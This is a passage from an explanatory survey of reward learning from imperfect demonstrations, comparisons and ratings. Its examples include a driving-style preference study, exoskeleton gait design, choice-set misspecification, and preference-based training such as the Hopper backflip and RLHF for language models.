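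*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) also uses bounds, but requires one optimal expert. The method is meant for settings like motor racing, where a company can record professionals, test drivers and trainees. The optimal expert shows which actions are best, and an imperfect expert with a known bound on how far they fall short limits how much worse the other actions can be. In the depot example, the optimal manager's record left a price range of 2.9 to 5.61. Adding the record of a manager who replaces at mileage 4, and wastes at most 1 from any starting mileage, narrows the range to between 4.68 and 5.61.

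An imperfect expert helps most when they behave very differently from the optimal one but do almost as well. An imperfect expert who behaves identically to the optimal one adds nothing. Poiani and colleagues also show that the learner needs enough data on every expert, and may need much more if the imperfect ones take some actions only rarely. Their requirement that one expert be optimal is reasonable for a racing team, but if nobody is optimal, only Kim and colleagues' version applies.

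### Failures and acceptable performance

Sometimes all we know about the demonstrations is which ones failed. Shiarlis and colleagues extended the maximum-entropy method to this case in 2016. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) explains that the learner still matches the feature expectations of the successful demonstrations, but also favours behaviour whose features differ from those of the failures. *Human-Interactive Subgoal Supervision for Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes the reward as having separate weights for what the learner gets from successes and from failures.

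Suppose a car matches the speed of the traffic in both its good and bad merges onto a motorway, but leaves a safe distance only in the good ones. From the failures, the learner can infer that matching speed alone does not make a merge good. But it may also learn to avoid things that merely happened to accompany failure. If most of the bad merges took place in the rain, and rain is one of the features, the learner may treat rain as part of the problem. The method also depends on correct labels and on a list of features that someone has written in advance.

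In 2011, Grollman and Billard worked only with failed demonstrations. According to Brown and colleagues, someone first had to sort the attempts into those that overshot the goal and those that undershot it. Attempts on both sides of a target show roughly where it is, even if none reaches it.

People may also stop improving because they are satisfied. A cook who stops at 3 teaspoons may know that 3.5 would be slightly better and not care. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (Shah, Agadakos and colleagues, 2025) starts from the theory that people often aim for an acceptable result, and that what they find acceptable varies from person to person and may change over time. Its method trains a policy to exceed the demonstrator's standards on unseen demonstrations, without estimating those standards. In experiments, the policy imitated the best demonstrations, or the best parts of them,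 more closely than existing methods did, and it was acceptable to the demonstrator much more often. Its true returns were competitive. The method is sensible if the user wants an acceptable result, but it does not guarantee the best possible one.

### What the demonstrations have to cover

Poor demonstrations help only if they vary in ways that matter to the reward being learned. Brown and colleagues calculated that about seven random comparisons are enough to rule out 99 per cent of the possible reward weights, but real comparisons are not random. The three comparisons among soups with 1, 2 and 3 teaspoons of salt all show only that more salt is better in this range. An oversalted soup would add more information. If the cook makes one with 4.5 teaspoons and ranks it between those with 2 and 3, a learner that assumes a reward of the form −(x − c)² can conclude that the best amount, c, is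 between 3.25 and 3.75.

Bounds leave the reward for a behaviour that nobody demonstrates largely unconstrained. If the best route to work is one that no driver has taken, a reward function that makes it worthless can satisfy any number of bounds. Kim and colleagues offer an optional penalty for actions that no demonstrator took, which makes the learner treat them as inferior. The penalty prevents the learner from recommending untested actions, but it can also exclude the best behaviour. In the depot, neither manager replaced an engine at mileage 3, so the penalty would count against doing so, even though it is the best action.

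The observer could recommend that action only because an engine costs the same at every mileage, so the managers' replacements at mileages 2 and 4 provided information about a replacement at 3. If each mileage had its own unknown price, their records would provide very little information about the price at 3. A practitioner who lacks such a connection between situations needs recordings from more of them, and someone who cannot perform the task at all cannot provide any.

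## Recognising when a task cannot be demonstrated

The cook and the depot managers could all do their tasks, though not always well, so the learner had demonstrations to work from. Other people cannot record a demonstration at all, or the one they record shows something other than what they want. These problems have several causes, which call for different remedies.

- The person's body cannot make the movement, as with paralysed legs and walking.
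- The machine's body differs from the person's. Anyone can show how to pick up a cup by hand, but a robot with a two-fingered gripper has no equivalent for most of what the fingers did.
- The person lacks the skill. Most people can tell when a lorry is well parked but could not reverse one into a loading bay.
- Trying is dangerous. A driving instructor will not skid at motorway speed to record the recovery.
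- The person wants something other than what they do. A fast driver may be a nervous passenger.

A lack of skill is often the easiest problem to handle, because practice helps and the methods for imperfect demonstrations apply. A simulator removes much of the danger of demonstrating a skid. When the demonstrator and the learner have different bodies, a recording can still show the goal even if the actions don't carry over. T-REX, which doesn't use actions, could in principle learn from where the cup went. None of this helps much with paralysis. A paralysed person could steer an animated figure with a joystick to show a walk that looks good to them, but they couldn't tell from the screen whether it would be comfortable.

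When people want something other than what they do, the recording looks clean, as it did for the walker at the closed café.

### Driving and being driven

Researchers who use inverse reinforcement learning to personalise self-driving cars have generally assumed that people want a car to drive as they do. *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) tested this assumption with 15 students in a driving simulator. Each participant first drove a course with 14 tasks, such as changing lanes behind a slow car or turning at a junction. In a second session, they rode as passengers while the simulated car repeated some of these tasks in four styles: their own, another participant's, an aggressive one and a defensive one. Participants did not know that one of the styles was their own, and the researchers changed the scenery, reordered the tasks and smoothed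 the steering because people in a pilot had recognised their own driving by the simulator's quirks.

Participants rated each style for comfort, safety, everyday use and similarity to their own driving. The researchers scored how defensive each style was, using measurements such as the distance to the car in front and the speed in turns. Nine of the 15 participants preferred a style other than their own on at least one task, and overall the preferred styles were significantly more defensive than the participants' own (p = 0.012). That test treated about 60 preferences from 15 people as separate observations, so it probably overstates the strength of the evidence. On one of the four test tasks, however, several participants had driven more cautiously than the defensive car, and participants on average preferred a more aggressive style than their own. One participant, riding in a replay of their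 own lane change, said it left more room than they would have.

On each task, between 80 and 93 per cent of people did prefer the style they had rated most like their own, and the correlation between preferred and perceived style was 0.86. But between 46 and 67 per cent failed to identify their actual style, and the correlation between perceived and actual style was only 0.40. So a person may sincerely ask for a car that drives like them and still dislike the result.

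The methods for biased or imperfect demonstrators do not address this problem, because these drivers may have driven exactly as they wanted to. Basu and colleagues cite earlier evidence that people prefer lower speeds when they are not in control. The reward therefore depends on who is driving, which never varies in recordings of a person's own driving. A learner could predict that person's driving perfectly and still produce a car that frightens them.

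The study was small, most of the participants were under 25, and the simulator gave no sense of motion. Participants could choose from only four styles, so the results do not show what they would ideally have wanted. In a later simulator study, *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), participants also misidentified their own style and generally rated it significantly below two of the alternatives.

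The procedure is also a useful check before relying on anyone's demonstrations. A designer can disguise a person's recording, play it back among some alternatives and ask that person which they would choose. The check requires a recording, which some people cannot make.

### The powered exoskeleton

A lower-body exoskeleton is a motorised frame worn on the legs. *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization* (Tucker, Novoseller et al., 2019) cites an estimate that about 6.4 million people in the United States could benefit from these devices. Some add force to a stride the wearer is already making, while others make the whole stride. Atalante, built by Wandercraft, can move the wearer's legs entirely by itself with 12 powered joints. Many other exoskeletons need crutches, or move at around 0.05 metres per second to stay balanced at every instant. Atalante walks without crutches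 and uses faster gaits, in which the body is not always balanced but each step leads stably into the next.

Engineers compute these gaits beforehand. They describe the desired joint movements as smooth curves, and an optimisation program looks for curves that return the legs to the same repeating pattern after each foot strikes the ground. The engineers set limits on features such as step length and foot height, and choose what the program should minimise. This is often the cost of transport, the energy needed to move a given weight a given distance. The program can therefore find an efficient, stable gait without any information about whether it is comfortable. Tucker and colleagues note that nobody understands well how the optimisation settings relate to what users prefer.

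A person with complete motor paraplegia cannot move their legs voluntarily. If they walk in the Atalante exoskeleton, the motors produce every leg movement in the recording, so none of those movements reveal the wearer's choices. A video from before an injury would show the person walking, but with a different body and without the heavy frame.

Even an able-bodied person would find it hard to demonstrate a gait while wearing the exoskeleton, because its motors drive the joints and the wearer cannot walk as usual. Engineers could record the same person walking without it, but that person balances using reflexes the exoskeleton doesn't have, so the same joint angles might make it fall over. Someone could also try to guide the joints by hand, but they would have to coordinate 12 of them while keeping the machine upright.

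Tucker and colleagues call exoskeleton walking non-intuitive and say that people find it hard to provide demonstrations or reliable numerical scores. They support this with studies from other fields, including the driving experiment, but did not test it on the exoskeleton. No test is needed to show that people with complete paralysis cannot demonstrate walking. Whether people can give reliable scores does need testing, and the answer may differ between tasks.

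These difficulties do not apply in the same way to people who walk with partial assistance, such as someone with weak muscles or some remaining movement after a stroke. They make part of each stride themselves, so their walking partly reflects what they want, but also what their muscles allow. A controller designed for one group may not suit the other. The editorial *Next Generation User-Adaptive Wearable Robots* describes a simulated controller for assisted squatting whose designers modelled the wearer's muscles as purely passive and warned that this was a limitation. The controller still needs checking with people who can make some movements themselves.

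### Reading inability as dislike

One condition on the checklist is that the learner knows which options were open to the person. This condition fails when the learner overlooks something the person cannot do. Suppose a person values gaits A, B and C at 0, 1 and 2. They cannot physically do C, so in ten demonstrations they show B seven times and A three times. The learner knows the values of A and B and considers two values for C, the true value of 2 and a false value of −2. It assumes the person is Boltzmann-rational with a rationality parameter of 1.

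If the learner thinks C was available, its predictions for a single demonstration are:

| Gait | If C is worth 2 | If C is worth −2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9.0% | 25.9% |
| B | 24.5% | 70.5% |
| C | 66.5% | 3.5% |

A and B are each about 2.88 times as likely if C is worth −2 as they are under its true value, so every demonstration multiplies the odds in favour of the false value by 2.88. Those odds are about 40,000 to 1 after ten demonstrations and over 1.5 billion to 1 after twenty. An exoskeleton might be able to perform C for this person, but the learner would choose B, and the person would not get the gait they like best.

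If the learner accounts for C being impossible, it predicts B 73 per cent of the time and A 27 per cent, whatever C is worth. The demonstrations therefore provide no evidence about C's value, and the learner's initial belief about it stays the same. This is correct, but it means that no number of demonstrations will reveal the person's favourite gait.

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies this kind of error in general. A choice set is the set of options a person chooses from, and it is misspecified when the learner is wrong about what those options are. In the paper's example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because they never notice the cheaper one beside it. A robot that assumes they saw both concludes that they like flashy packaging and paying more. The shopper was physically able to pick up either packet, so this mistake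 can happen without any physical limitation.

Freedman and colleagues tested several types of misspecification on simulated grids, where a path to a goal might cross lava. A simulated person chose the best path from a limited set. The learner inferred from that choice how much the person minded the lava and the time taken, sometimes using the wrong set of available paths. The researchers measured regret, which is how much less true reward the learner earned than it would have with the correct choice set.

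The median regret was zero for every type of error, since most errors did not change the learner's plan, but the averages differed a great deal. When the learner's choice set contained everything the person could do plus a better option that they could not do, as in the gait example, the average regret was 0.228 and the maximum was 1.64. When the choice set also left out some of the person's real options, the average was 2.059 and the maximum was 24.7.

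In the gait example, suppose the person shows B all ten times, and the learner assumes the only options were B and C. Because it never considers A, it cannot infer that the person was choosing the better of two gaits. The person apparently turned down C every time, so the learner now favours the false value by about 310,000 to 1. Freedman and colleagues found that the worst errors occur when the person's choice is the worst option in the learner's choice set, which leads the learner to infer the opposite of what the person wants.

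They suggest that assuming a large choice set may be safer, because it makes the worst type of error less likely. This would help the learner that left out A, but the one that wrongly included C needs a smaller choice set. They also suggest that a robot could check its assumptions with the person, which seems more useful here. A physiotherapist can measure how far a patient's knee bends before anyone interprets how the patient walks.

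If the person demonstrates an option outside the learner's choice set, the learner can detect that the set is wrong. Freedman and colleagues recommend that it then fall back on a safe behaviour. In the gait example, the learner gets no such warning, because A and B are both in its choice set and the absence of gait C looks the same whether the person avoids it or cannot do it.

Partial ability makes the choice set harder to define. Suppose the person can do C, but the effort lowers its value to them from 2 to −1. They will then demonstrate C about 9 per cent of the time, and a learner that ignores effort can infer the −1 accurately from enough demonstrations. But if an exoskeleton supplies the effort, C is worth 2 again, and the learner will choose the wrong gait because its estimate is accurate only for unassisted walking. For people who walk with partial assistance, the learner therefore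 needs to estimate effort separately from preference.

### Whose goals the substitutes serve

If the wearer cannot demonstrate a gait, engineers can instead use a healthy person's gait, or a model of one, as the demonstration. *Active Assistance for Pathological Gait using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, 2025), a master's thesis from the Technical University of Munich, does this entirely in simulation. The expert is a model of a healthy body with 14 muscles, walking at 1.2 metres per second under the control of simulated reflexes. The patients are versions of the same model with an impairment, such as a shortened hamstring. Four motors at the hips and knees represent the exoskeleton, and the controller learns to imitate the healthy model through the adversarial method GAIL.

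Zhang compared the gaits using dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses one movement in time to match another before measuring the difference. In one version of the training, this difference fell from 0.530 to 0.173 for the patient with the short hamstring. But the squared error, which does not adjust for timing, rose from 0.91 before correction to 1.00 after. The exoskeleton made the shape of the movement more normal but did not match the healthy timing.

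The results were more mixed when a single controller had to handle three impairments. Zhang tried compressing the observations given to the discriminator and, separately, adding a memory network to process the sequence of observations. The table gives the difference from the healthy gait after time warping, so lower is better.

| Impairment | No assistance | Compressed observations | Memory network |
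|---|---|---|---|
| Short hamstring | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Weak hamstring | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| Weak hip flexor | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.63 |

The controller with compressed observations could not keep the model walking for long when the patient had a combination of hamstring problems that was not in the training set. *Active Gait Rehabilitation using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a short paper from the same project by Zhang, Drolet and colleagues, reports a clearer improvement for a single impairment. A combined measure of the difference in energy use, ground forces, trunk speed and joint movement fell from 14.33 to 6.89.

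Even a perfect match would not reveal the patient's goals, because the reward measures resemblance to the healthy model, which follows reflex rules and has no preferences about walking. This may be a good target in rehabilitation, where patients often want to regain a typical gait. But the controller receives only joint angles and velocities, so if a normal stride painfully stretches a short hamstring, it cannot detect the pain. *Robust walking control of a lower limb rehabilitation exoskeleton* also trains a controller in simulation to imitate a reference walk, so there too, whoever chooses the reference decides how the patient should walk.

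Another approach is to infer a goal from the person and the device together. *Inferring Human-Robot Performance Objectives During Locomotion Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) studied a robotic knee prosthesis, which replaces part of the leg rather than surrounding it as an exoskeleton does. Three people without disabilities wore the prosthesis with an adapter and walked on a treadmill at 0.6 metres per second. A reinforcement learning program had tuned the knee to follow a preset pattern of movement. The researchers measured how far the knee's peak angle and timing departed from this pattern, and inferred how much weight the combined system of person and prosthesis gave to each departure.

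They then repeated the experiment with a screen showing wearers how long they stood on the prosthetic leg, so they could aim for a target duration they had chosen themselves. Both errors fell. The inferred weight on the peak angle, relative to the weight on timing, dropped by 42, 29 and 28 per cent for the three wearers, as expected if they were paying more attention to timing. The method therefore did detect a change in behaviour.

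The weights may not describe the wearer's goal, because the engineers chose the knee pattern and the two features, and the controller was working towards that pattern throughout. Liu and colleagues also changed the damping of the prosthetic knee in simulations using inverse optimal control. For one simulated wearer, the corresponding ratio of weights fell by 46 per cent, although a simulated wearer has no preferences that could have changed. A shift in the weights therefore does not by itself show that the person wants something different.

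Liu and colleagues call the result a collective objective and acknowledge that "we do not know all the aspects that a user cares about". The method can be informative about a wearer who contributes to the movement. If the wearer is completely paralysed, the controller produces all the deliberate movement, and the inferred objective would mostly reflect what the engineers had already programmed the controller to do.

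Engineers can also write the objective themselves instead of inferring it. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Experiment-free exoskeleton assistance via learning in simulation*, used reinforcement learning on simulated bodies to train a controller for a hip exoskeleton, with no human trials during training. The device then cut wearers' metabolic rate, the rate at which the body uses energy, by 24.3 per cent in walking and 13.1 per cent in running. This is evidence that designers can develop useful assistance without demonstrations from the eventual wearer. The University of Michigan's *Simulation training improves performance in robotic exoskeletons* notes that the study involved able-bodied people, and that tests with older adults and people with neurological conditions were at an early stage.

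Energy use is a poor guide to the preferences of someone whose exoskeleton does all the walking. Tucker and colleagues measured it in the Atalante exoskeleton and found that it was not useful for determining which gaits people preferred, because the wearers did not need to make any effort to walk. Saving energy is a reasonable goal for people whose own muscles do much of the work, though they may also care about comfort or stability.

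## Learning from comparisons, suggestions and ratings

Someone who cannot demonstrate a gait can still try walking with one and say whether it felt better than the last. The person judges behaviour that the system produces. The learner still has to infer a reward function and needs a behavioural model, but the model now describes how people answer questions rather than how they act.

### From an answer to a reward

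In a pairwise comparison, a person experiences behaviours i and j and says which they prefer. The usual likelihood is the formula that T-REX applied to ranked demonstrations, with a rationality parameter α added:

P(i over j) = L(α(r_i − r_j)), where L(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)).

This is the logistic model. Two equally good behaviours are each chosen half the time, and larger differences in value produce more consistent answers. The main alternative, the probit model, assumes that the person's impression of each behaviour is its true value plus a normally distributed error, and that they pick the behaviour with the higher impression. Then P(i over j) = F((r_i − r_j)/s), where F is the cumulative normal distribution and s is the spread of the difference between the two errors.

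The logistic and probit models differ mainly in how likely they make surprising answers. Suppose both give an option a 73 per cent chance of being chosen when it is better by 1. An option that is worse by 6 is then chosen about once in 400 comparisons under the logistic model, but only about once in 9,000 under the probit. A learner that uses the probit model therefore revises its estimates more sharply after a surprising answer.

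In the example with three gaits, worth 0, 1 and 2 to the person, ten demonstrations led the learner to assign odds of about 40,000 to 1 to gait C being worth −2, because its model didn't account for the person being unable to perform C. An exoskeleton could walk the person through B and then C, and they might say that C was better. With an α of 1, this answer has a probability of 73 per cent if C is worth 2 and 4.7 per cent if it is worth −2, so it favours the true value by about 15 to 1. Four such answers favour it by about 56,000 to 1, enough to outweigh the demonstrations.

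Someone this noisy would prefer B over C 27 per cent of the time, and each of those answers would favour the false value by 3.5 to 1, so the learner would typically need six or seven questions. It would do better to correct its mistake about what the person could demonstrate, after which a single answer would put the odds at 15 to 1.

Comparisons can also distinguish reward functions that no demonstration in the same environment can tell apart. The shaped rewards for the depot led to the same behaviour as the true ones. But suppose someone asks the manager whether she would rather pay the month's bill for keeping an engine at mileage 1 or for replacing one at mileage 3. The true rewards are −1 and −5, so she chooses the first. The shaped rewards are −4.2 and +3.4, so under them she would choose the second. Some ambiguity remains, because adding the same amount to the value of every behaviour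 changes no answers, and the scale of the rewards still depends on α.

### Suggestions, corrections and ratings

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, fitted many kinds of feedback into one formula. They treat each piece of feedback as a choice c from a set of options, and use a grounding function ψ to translate each option into a behaviour that has a reward:

P(c|r) = exp(α r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(α r(ψ(c′))),

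where the sum runs over all the options c′ in the set. The kinds of feedback differ in their options and in what those options stand for.

| Feedback | Options | Behaviour each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two behaviours shown | Itself |
| Demonstration | Everything the person could have done | Itself |
| Suggestion | The original behaviour and the altered one | Itself |
| Physical correction | Every push the person could have given | The original movement, bent smoothly to fit the push |
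| Switching off | Pressing the button or leaving it alone | Stopping there, or carrying on |
| Praise or criticism | Praise and criticism | What the system did, or what the person expected |

The learner treats a suggestion, also called coactive feedback, as a comparison. If the wearer of an exoskeleton asks for a longer step, the learner records that the wearer prefers the same gait with a longer step to the one they just used. The suggestion only has to be an improvement. The wearer is predicting what they will like, because they haven't felt the longer step, so it may be sensible to give suggestions a lower α than comparisons.

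A physical correction can give the learner more information than a comparison. Suppose a robot arm carries a cup 30 centimetres above a table, someone pushes it down to 20, and the person's reward falls with the squared distance from their preferred height. If the learner treats the push as an error-free suggestion that 20 is better than 30, it concludes that the preferred height is below 25 centimetres. If it assumes that the person chose the best possible push, it concludes that the height is 20. The second conclusion is more precise, but it is wrong if the person stopped pushing because the arm was stiff. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge the risk of assuming the wrong set of options for the person to choose from.

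Ordinal labels need a slightly different likelihood. The model places cut-offs b₁, b₂ and so on along the reward scale, and the person gives label k when their noisy impression falls between two neighbouring cut-offs:

P(label k) = L(α(b_k − r)) − L(α(b_{k−1} − r)).

The lowest cut-off is minus infinity and the highest is plus infinity. With the labels bad, neutral and good, an α of 1, and inner cut-offs at −0.5 and 1.5, the person calls gait C good 62 per cent of the time if it is worth 2, but only 3 per cent of the time if it is worth −2.

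Ratings can show whether even the best option is any good. Someone who hates all three gaits can still rank them, and the ranking alone would not show that they hate them all. But the learner has to be given the cut-offs between ratings or estimate them, and two people may mean different things by "good". One person's standards can also change. Jeon and colleagues cite experiments in which people praised or criticised a learner relative to what they expected of it, which is why the last row of the table includes the expected behaviour. As a system improves, people may start to criticise a performance they once praised, and a learner that takes the labels literally will infer that the performance has become worse.

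To combine different kinds of feedback, the learner multiplies their probabilities, with a separate α for each kind. This assumes that the pieces of feedback are independent of each other once the reward is known. If the wearer rates C as good and also prefers it to B, the product is about 330 to 1 in favour of the true value. That overstates the evidence if both judgements come from a single walk that happened to go well.

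Jeon and colleagues add that a person's choice of which type of feedback to give is itself informative. For example, someone who switches a robot off when they could have nudged it presumably thought a nudge would not be enough.

### Teaching a backflip

Most earlier work on comparisons dealt with small problems or relied on features that someone had listed by hand. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, applied the idea to neural networks and much harder tasks. Their system runs three processes at the same time:

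1. A policy acts in the environment and learns by trial and error to earn as much predicted reward as it can.
2. The system picks pairs of clips from the policy's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and a person says which is better, calls them equal or declines to compare them.
3. A neural network adjusts its predicted rewards to fit all the answers so far.

The likelihood is logistic, except that the researchers assumed people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, because people sometimes make mistakes even when the right answer is obvious. Under this assumption, no single answer can shift the odds by more than 19 to 1. In the gait example, "C over B" would shift the odds by 7.6 to 1 instead of 15 to 1.

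On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match reinforcement learning with the true reward. Contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm answered most of the questions, taking three to five seconds over each. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were more mixed. The policy never got past the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to judge. In the racing game Enduro, it beat a standard program trained on the real score. That program rarely overtook another car by random exploration, but the contractors favoured any progress towards overtaking, so the policy could learn before it was able to pass a car. Each result with human answers came from a single run.

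The researchers then taught a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper to do backflips. Nobody can demonstrate a backflip in Hopper's body, and it is hard to write a reward function for one. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could flip, land upright and repeat. This shows that people can teach a movement they can recognise but not demonstrate. However, the researchers made the comparisons themselves and judged the result by eye, so this is little evidence of how well an ordinary user would do.

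The timing of the questions mattered. When the system asked them all at the beginning, the policy later moved on to behaviour that the early clips had not covered. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it played endless rallies, much as T-REX did when it learned from a fixed set of demonstrations.

Christiano and colleagues also report that people gave more consistent comparisons than numerical scores. When they tested the two directly, they used simulated answers. On the robot tasks, comparisons worked much better even though the simulated scores were exact, probably because the rewards varied so much in size that a network had trouble predicting them. On the Atari games, neither was consistently better.

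Developers now train language models in much the same way. People compare two answers to the same prompt, a reward model learns to predict their choices using the logistic formula, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Some developers skip the separate reward model and adjust the language model to fit the comparisons directly. Another language model often makes some of the comparisons. Where software can check an answer, as in much of mathematics and programming, developers often reward correctness and keep comparisons for qualities such as clarity and tone.

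### Choosing informative questions

An answer to a two-way comparison gives at most one bit of information, enough to halve a set of equally likely candidate reward functions. Identifying one reward function among 1,000 therefore takes at least ten answers, even from someone who never makes a mistake, and many more if the questions are badly chosen.

In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017), Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues had the learner design its own questions. The learner gives each candidate reward function a weight and constructs pairs of trajectories that the car or robot could follow. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018) explains how it chooses between pairs. For each question, it finds the answer that would remove less of the total weight, and it then asks the question for which that amount is largest. In simulated driving, the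 2017 method approached the right reward function faster than methods that did not choose their questions or did not construct them. Sadigh and colleagues also tested it with people.

*Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) later used the same criterion with ten people, who each answered 150 questions about a driving task and 150 about a robot that tosses objects. The learner prepared the questions ten at a time to reduce waiting. From watching the driving, the researchers judged that about 70 answers were enough to make it safe and sensible.

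*Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2021) identified a flaw in this rule. Suppose the learner asks the person to compare a trajectory with itself. Under the logistic model, either answer has a probability of one half whatever the person wants, so the update halves the weight of every candidate. The question gets the best possible score because it removes half the total weight, but the candidates' relative weights stay the same.

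Their alternative maximises the expected information from the answer:

information = H(answer) − E[ H(answer | r) ].

H is entropy, measured in bits. The first term is high when the learner cannot predict the answer. The second is high when the person would be unsure how to answer even though they know what they want, so subtracting it penalises hard questions. The table applies both criteria to the gait example, with C equally likely to be worth 2 or −2.

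| Question | Weight removed by the less useful answer | Expected information |
|---|---|---|
| C or A? | 0.50 | 0.47 bits |
| C or B? | 0.39 | 0.41 bits |
| A or B? | 0.27 | 0 bits |
| The same gait twice | 0.50 | 0 bits |

Real systems rarely ask people to compare two identical options, but the options can be nearly identical. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a car asking its passenger whether to merge at 24.9 or 25.1 miles an hour. The question divides the range of possible speeds neatly, but it is useless to ask a person. In their user studies, 15 people answered questions about driving and tossing, and 12 answered questions about a physical robot arm. Of the 30 questions in each task, half were chosen for information and half by the other criterion. People found the questions chosen for information significantly easier in all three tasks.

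The learner can also let people answer "about equal". Bıyık and colleagues model this with a smallest noticeable difference, which they set at 1. In the gait example, someone who values C at 2 would call B and C about equal 38 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent if they valued C at −2, so this answer is evidence about C's true value. The information criterion also gives a rule for when to stop. The designer assigns each question a penalty, such as the time it takes, and the learner stops when no question is expected to provide enough information to justify its penalty.

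Choosing questions deliberately does not always help. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward networks and asked about the clips on which the networks' predictions differed most. On some tasks, this did worse than choosing clips at random.

### Demonstrate first, or compare?

People who can demonstrate a task can usually also compare attempts at it, so a designer has to decide which to ask for. Jeon and colleagues let a learner choose between demonstrations and comparisons on simulated grids. Demonstrations were best early on, when the learner had little information about the reward, and comparisons were better later for fine-tuning.

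Bıyık and colleagues built a system called DemPref around that order. In three simulated tasks, they counted how many comparisons a learner without a demonstration needed to match a learner with one demonstration and ten comparisons. It needed 30 for driving, 35 for landing a spacecraft and 20 for reaching with a robot arm. More demonstrations did not always help. Three were better than one for the spacecraft but worse for the robot arm, where good demonstrations are hard to produce.

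They then asked 15 people to train a physical robot arm to reach a target while staying low and avoiding an obstacle. Each person used two methods: five demonstrations with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, and one demonstration followed by 15 comparisons. People thought the robot trained partly with comparisons did the task better, and more of them would choose that method again (p < 0.05 for both). Many had struggled to steer the arm from a keyboard. In several cases the robot trained only on demonstrations made no attempt to reach the target, because it had learned to give the obstacle too much weight. Participants did not find the comparison method easier, though, and some complained about waiting around 45 seconds for each question. The study had no group that used comparisons alone, so it does not show how much the one demonstration contributed.

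Bıyık and colleagues also offer a proof that using the demonstrations first yields at least as much information as using them last. A demonstration that the learner did not ask for provides the same information whenever it arrives, but the learner can target its questions better after seeing it. This argument is convincing for a single question but seems less secure for a long series, because the learner picks its questions one at a time, and the best next question does not always begin the best series. In their simulations, the order made only a small difference.

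*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2023) challenged the habit of always starting with demonstrations. On simulated grids with 1,000 candidate reward functions, demonstrations were more informative than comparisons when the simulated person was highly rational, but comparisons were more informative when the person acted very suboptimally. This was true even when the person was equally rational in giving both kinds of feedback.

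A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a person's favourite step length is equally likely to be any of four lengths, and their reward falls by 1 for each place a step is from the favourite. They can either demonstrate one of the four lengths or compare the shortest with the longest. The table shows how much the learner can expect to find out from each option.

| Rationality parameter | One demonstration | One comparison |
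|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.024 bits | 0.035 bits |
| 1 | 0.47 bits | 0.44 bits |
| 3 | 1.57 bits | 0.86 bits |

A careful person's demonstration singles out one of the four lengths, which no two-way question can do. Someone whose choices are very noisy often demonstrates one of the middle lengths, which is weak evidence of their favourite, while in the comparison they choose between only the two most informative options.

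These findings conflict less than they seem to. Jeon and colleagues simulated people who never made mistakes, and demonstrations should do best in that case. The proof by Bıyık and colleagues concerns when to use demonstrations that the learner will receive anyway, whereas Ghosal and colleagues ask which kind of feedback is worth requesting. In practice, the choice depends on how noisy the person's demonstrations are compared with their answers.

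Ghosal and colleagues suggest measuring this by giving people a known goal and seeing how well they pursue it. They tried this with seven people, who each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five assigned reward functions. The researchers deliberately made the controls slippery so that demonstrations would be difficult. The participants' comparisons were close to optimal, so fitting α made little difference when learning from them. Fitting α improved learning from demonstrations, and helped most when the learner could choose which kind of feedback to request. Because the study had only seven participants and used deliberately difficult controls, it cannot show how large the benefit would be elsewhere.

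When α is unknown, Ghosal and colleagues recommend erring on the low side. Underestimating α mostly just slows learning, but overestimating it makes the learner treat mistakes as strong evidence and assign high probability to the wrong reward function. This advice also applies to answers from someone who cannot demonstrate at all, although the comparison between the two sources doesn't arise in that case.

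### When the answers mislead

People can only compare the options that the system shows them. If the exoskeleton never performs gait C, a hundred answers about A and B will not reveal that C is better. Christiano and colleagues' simulated robots started out moving at random and could fall over thousands of times, which would be unsafe for a person in an exoskeleton. The system therefore needs a way to generate candidate gaits that are safe and different enough to be worth judging. A library of gaits computed in advance can supply some of these, and the person can suggest options that the library lacks.

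The person must also experience both options and remember the first while judging the second. That is easy with two short clips, but walking in two gaits takes much longer and must be done one gait at a time. Ghosal and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people remember the most intense moments of an experience and neglect the rest, so a single stumble might decide a comparison between two similar gaits. When they simulated demonstrators with this bias, fitting α reduced the damage, but a learner with a correct model of the bias often did much better still. Fitting α did not help with demonstrators who were too optimistic. Repeating a comparison in the opposite order would help to detect whether order affects the person's choice, but it would require more walking.

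Learning from people's answers requires a model of how they choose them, just as learning from actions does. The usual model assumes that people add up the rewards within each clip, which may be wrong. Knox and colleagues have proposed that people instead judge regret, meaning how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best possible from the same starting point. Suppose the depot manager watches one clip in which someone keeps an engine at mileage 1 and another in which someone replaces an engine at mileage 3. Both decisions are correct, so both have zero regret, and if she judges by regret she calls the clips equally good. A learner that assumes she is adding up rewards concludes that a new engine costs the same as a month's maintenance at mileage 1. It therefore infers a price of 1 instead of 5, and recommends replacing engines at mileage 2 or earlier.

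Asking her which bill she would rather pay avoids the confusion, because the question leaves out what happens next. It is harder to word a question about a gait or a backflip so precisely. Christiano and colleagues also found answers harder to interpret because their clips usually began in different situations. Their method worked anyway. A learned reward that includes some credit for future prospects may still produce good behaviour in the environment where people judged it, but, as with the depot's shaped rewards, it becomes risky when the environment changes.

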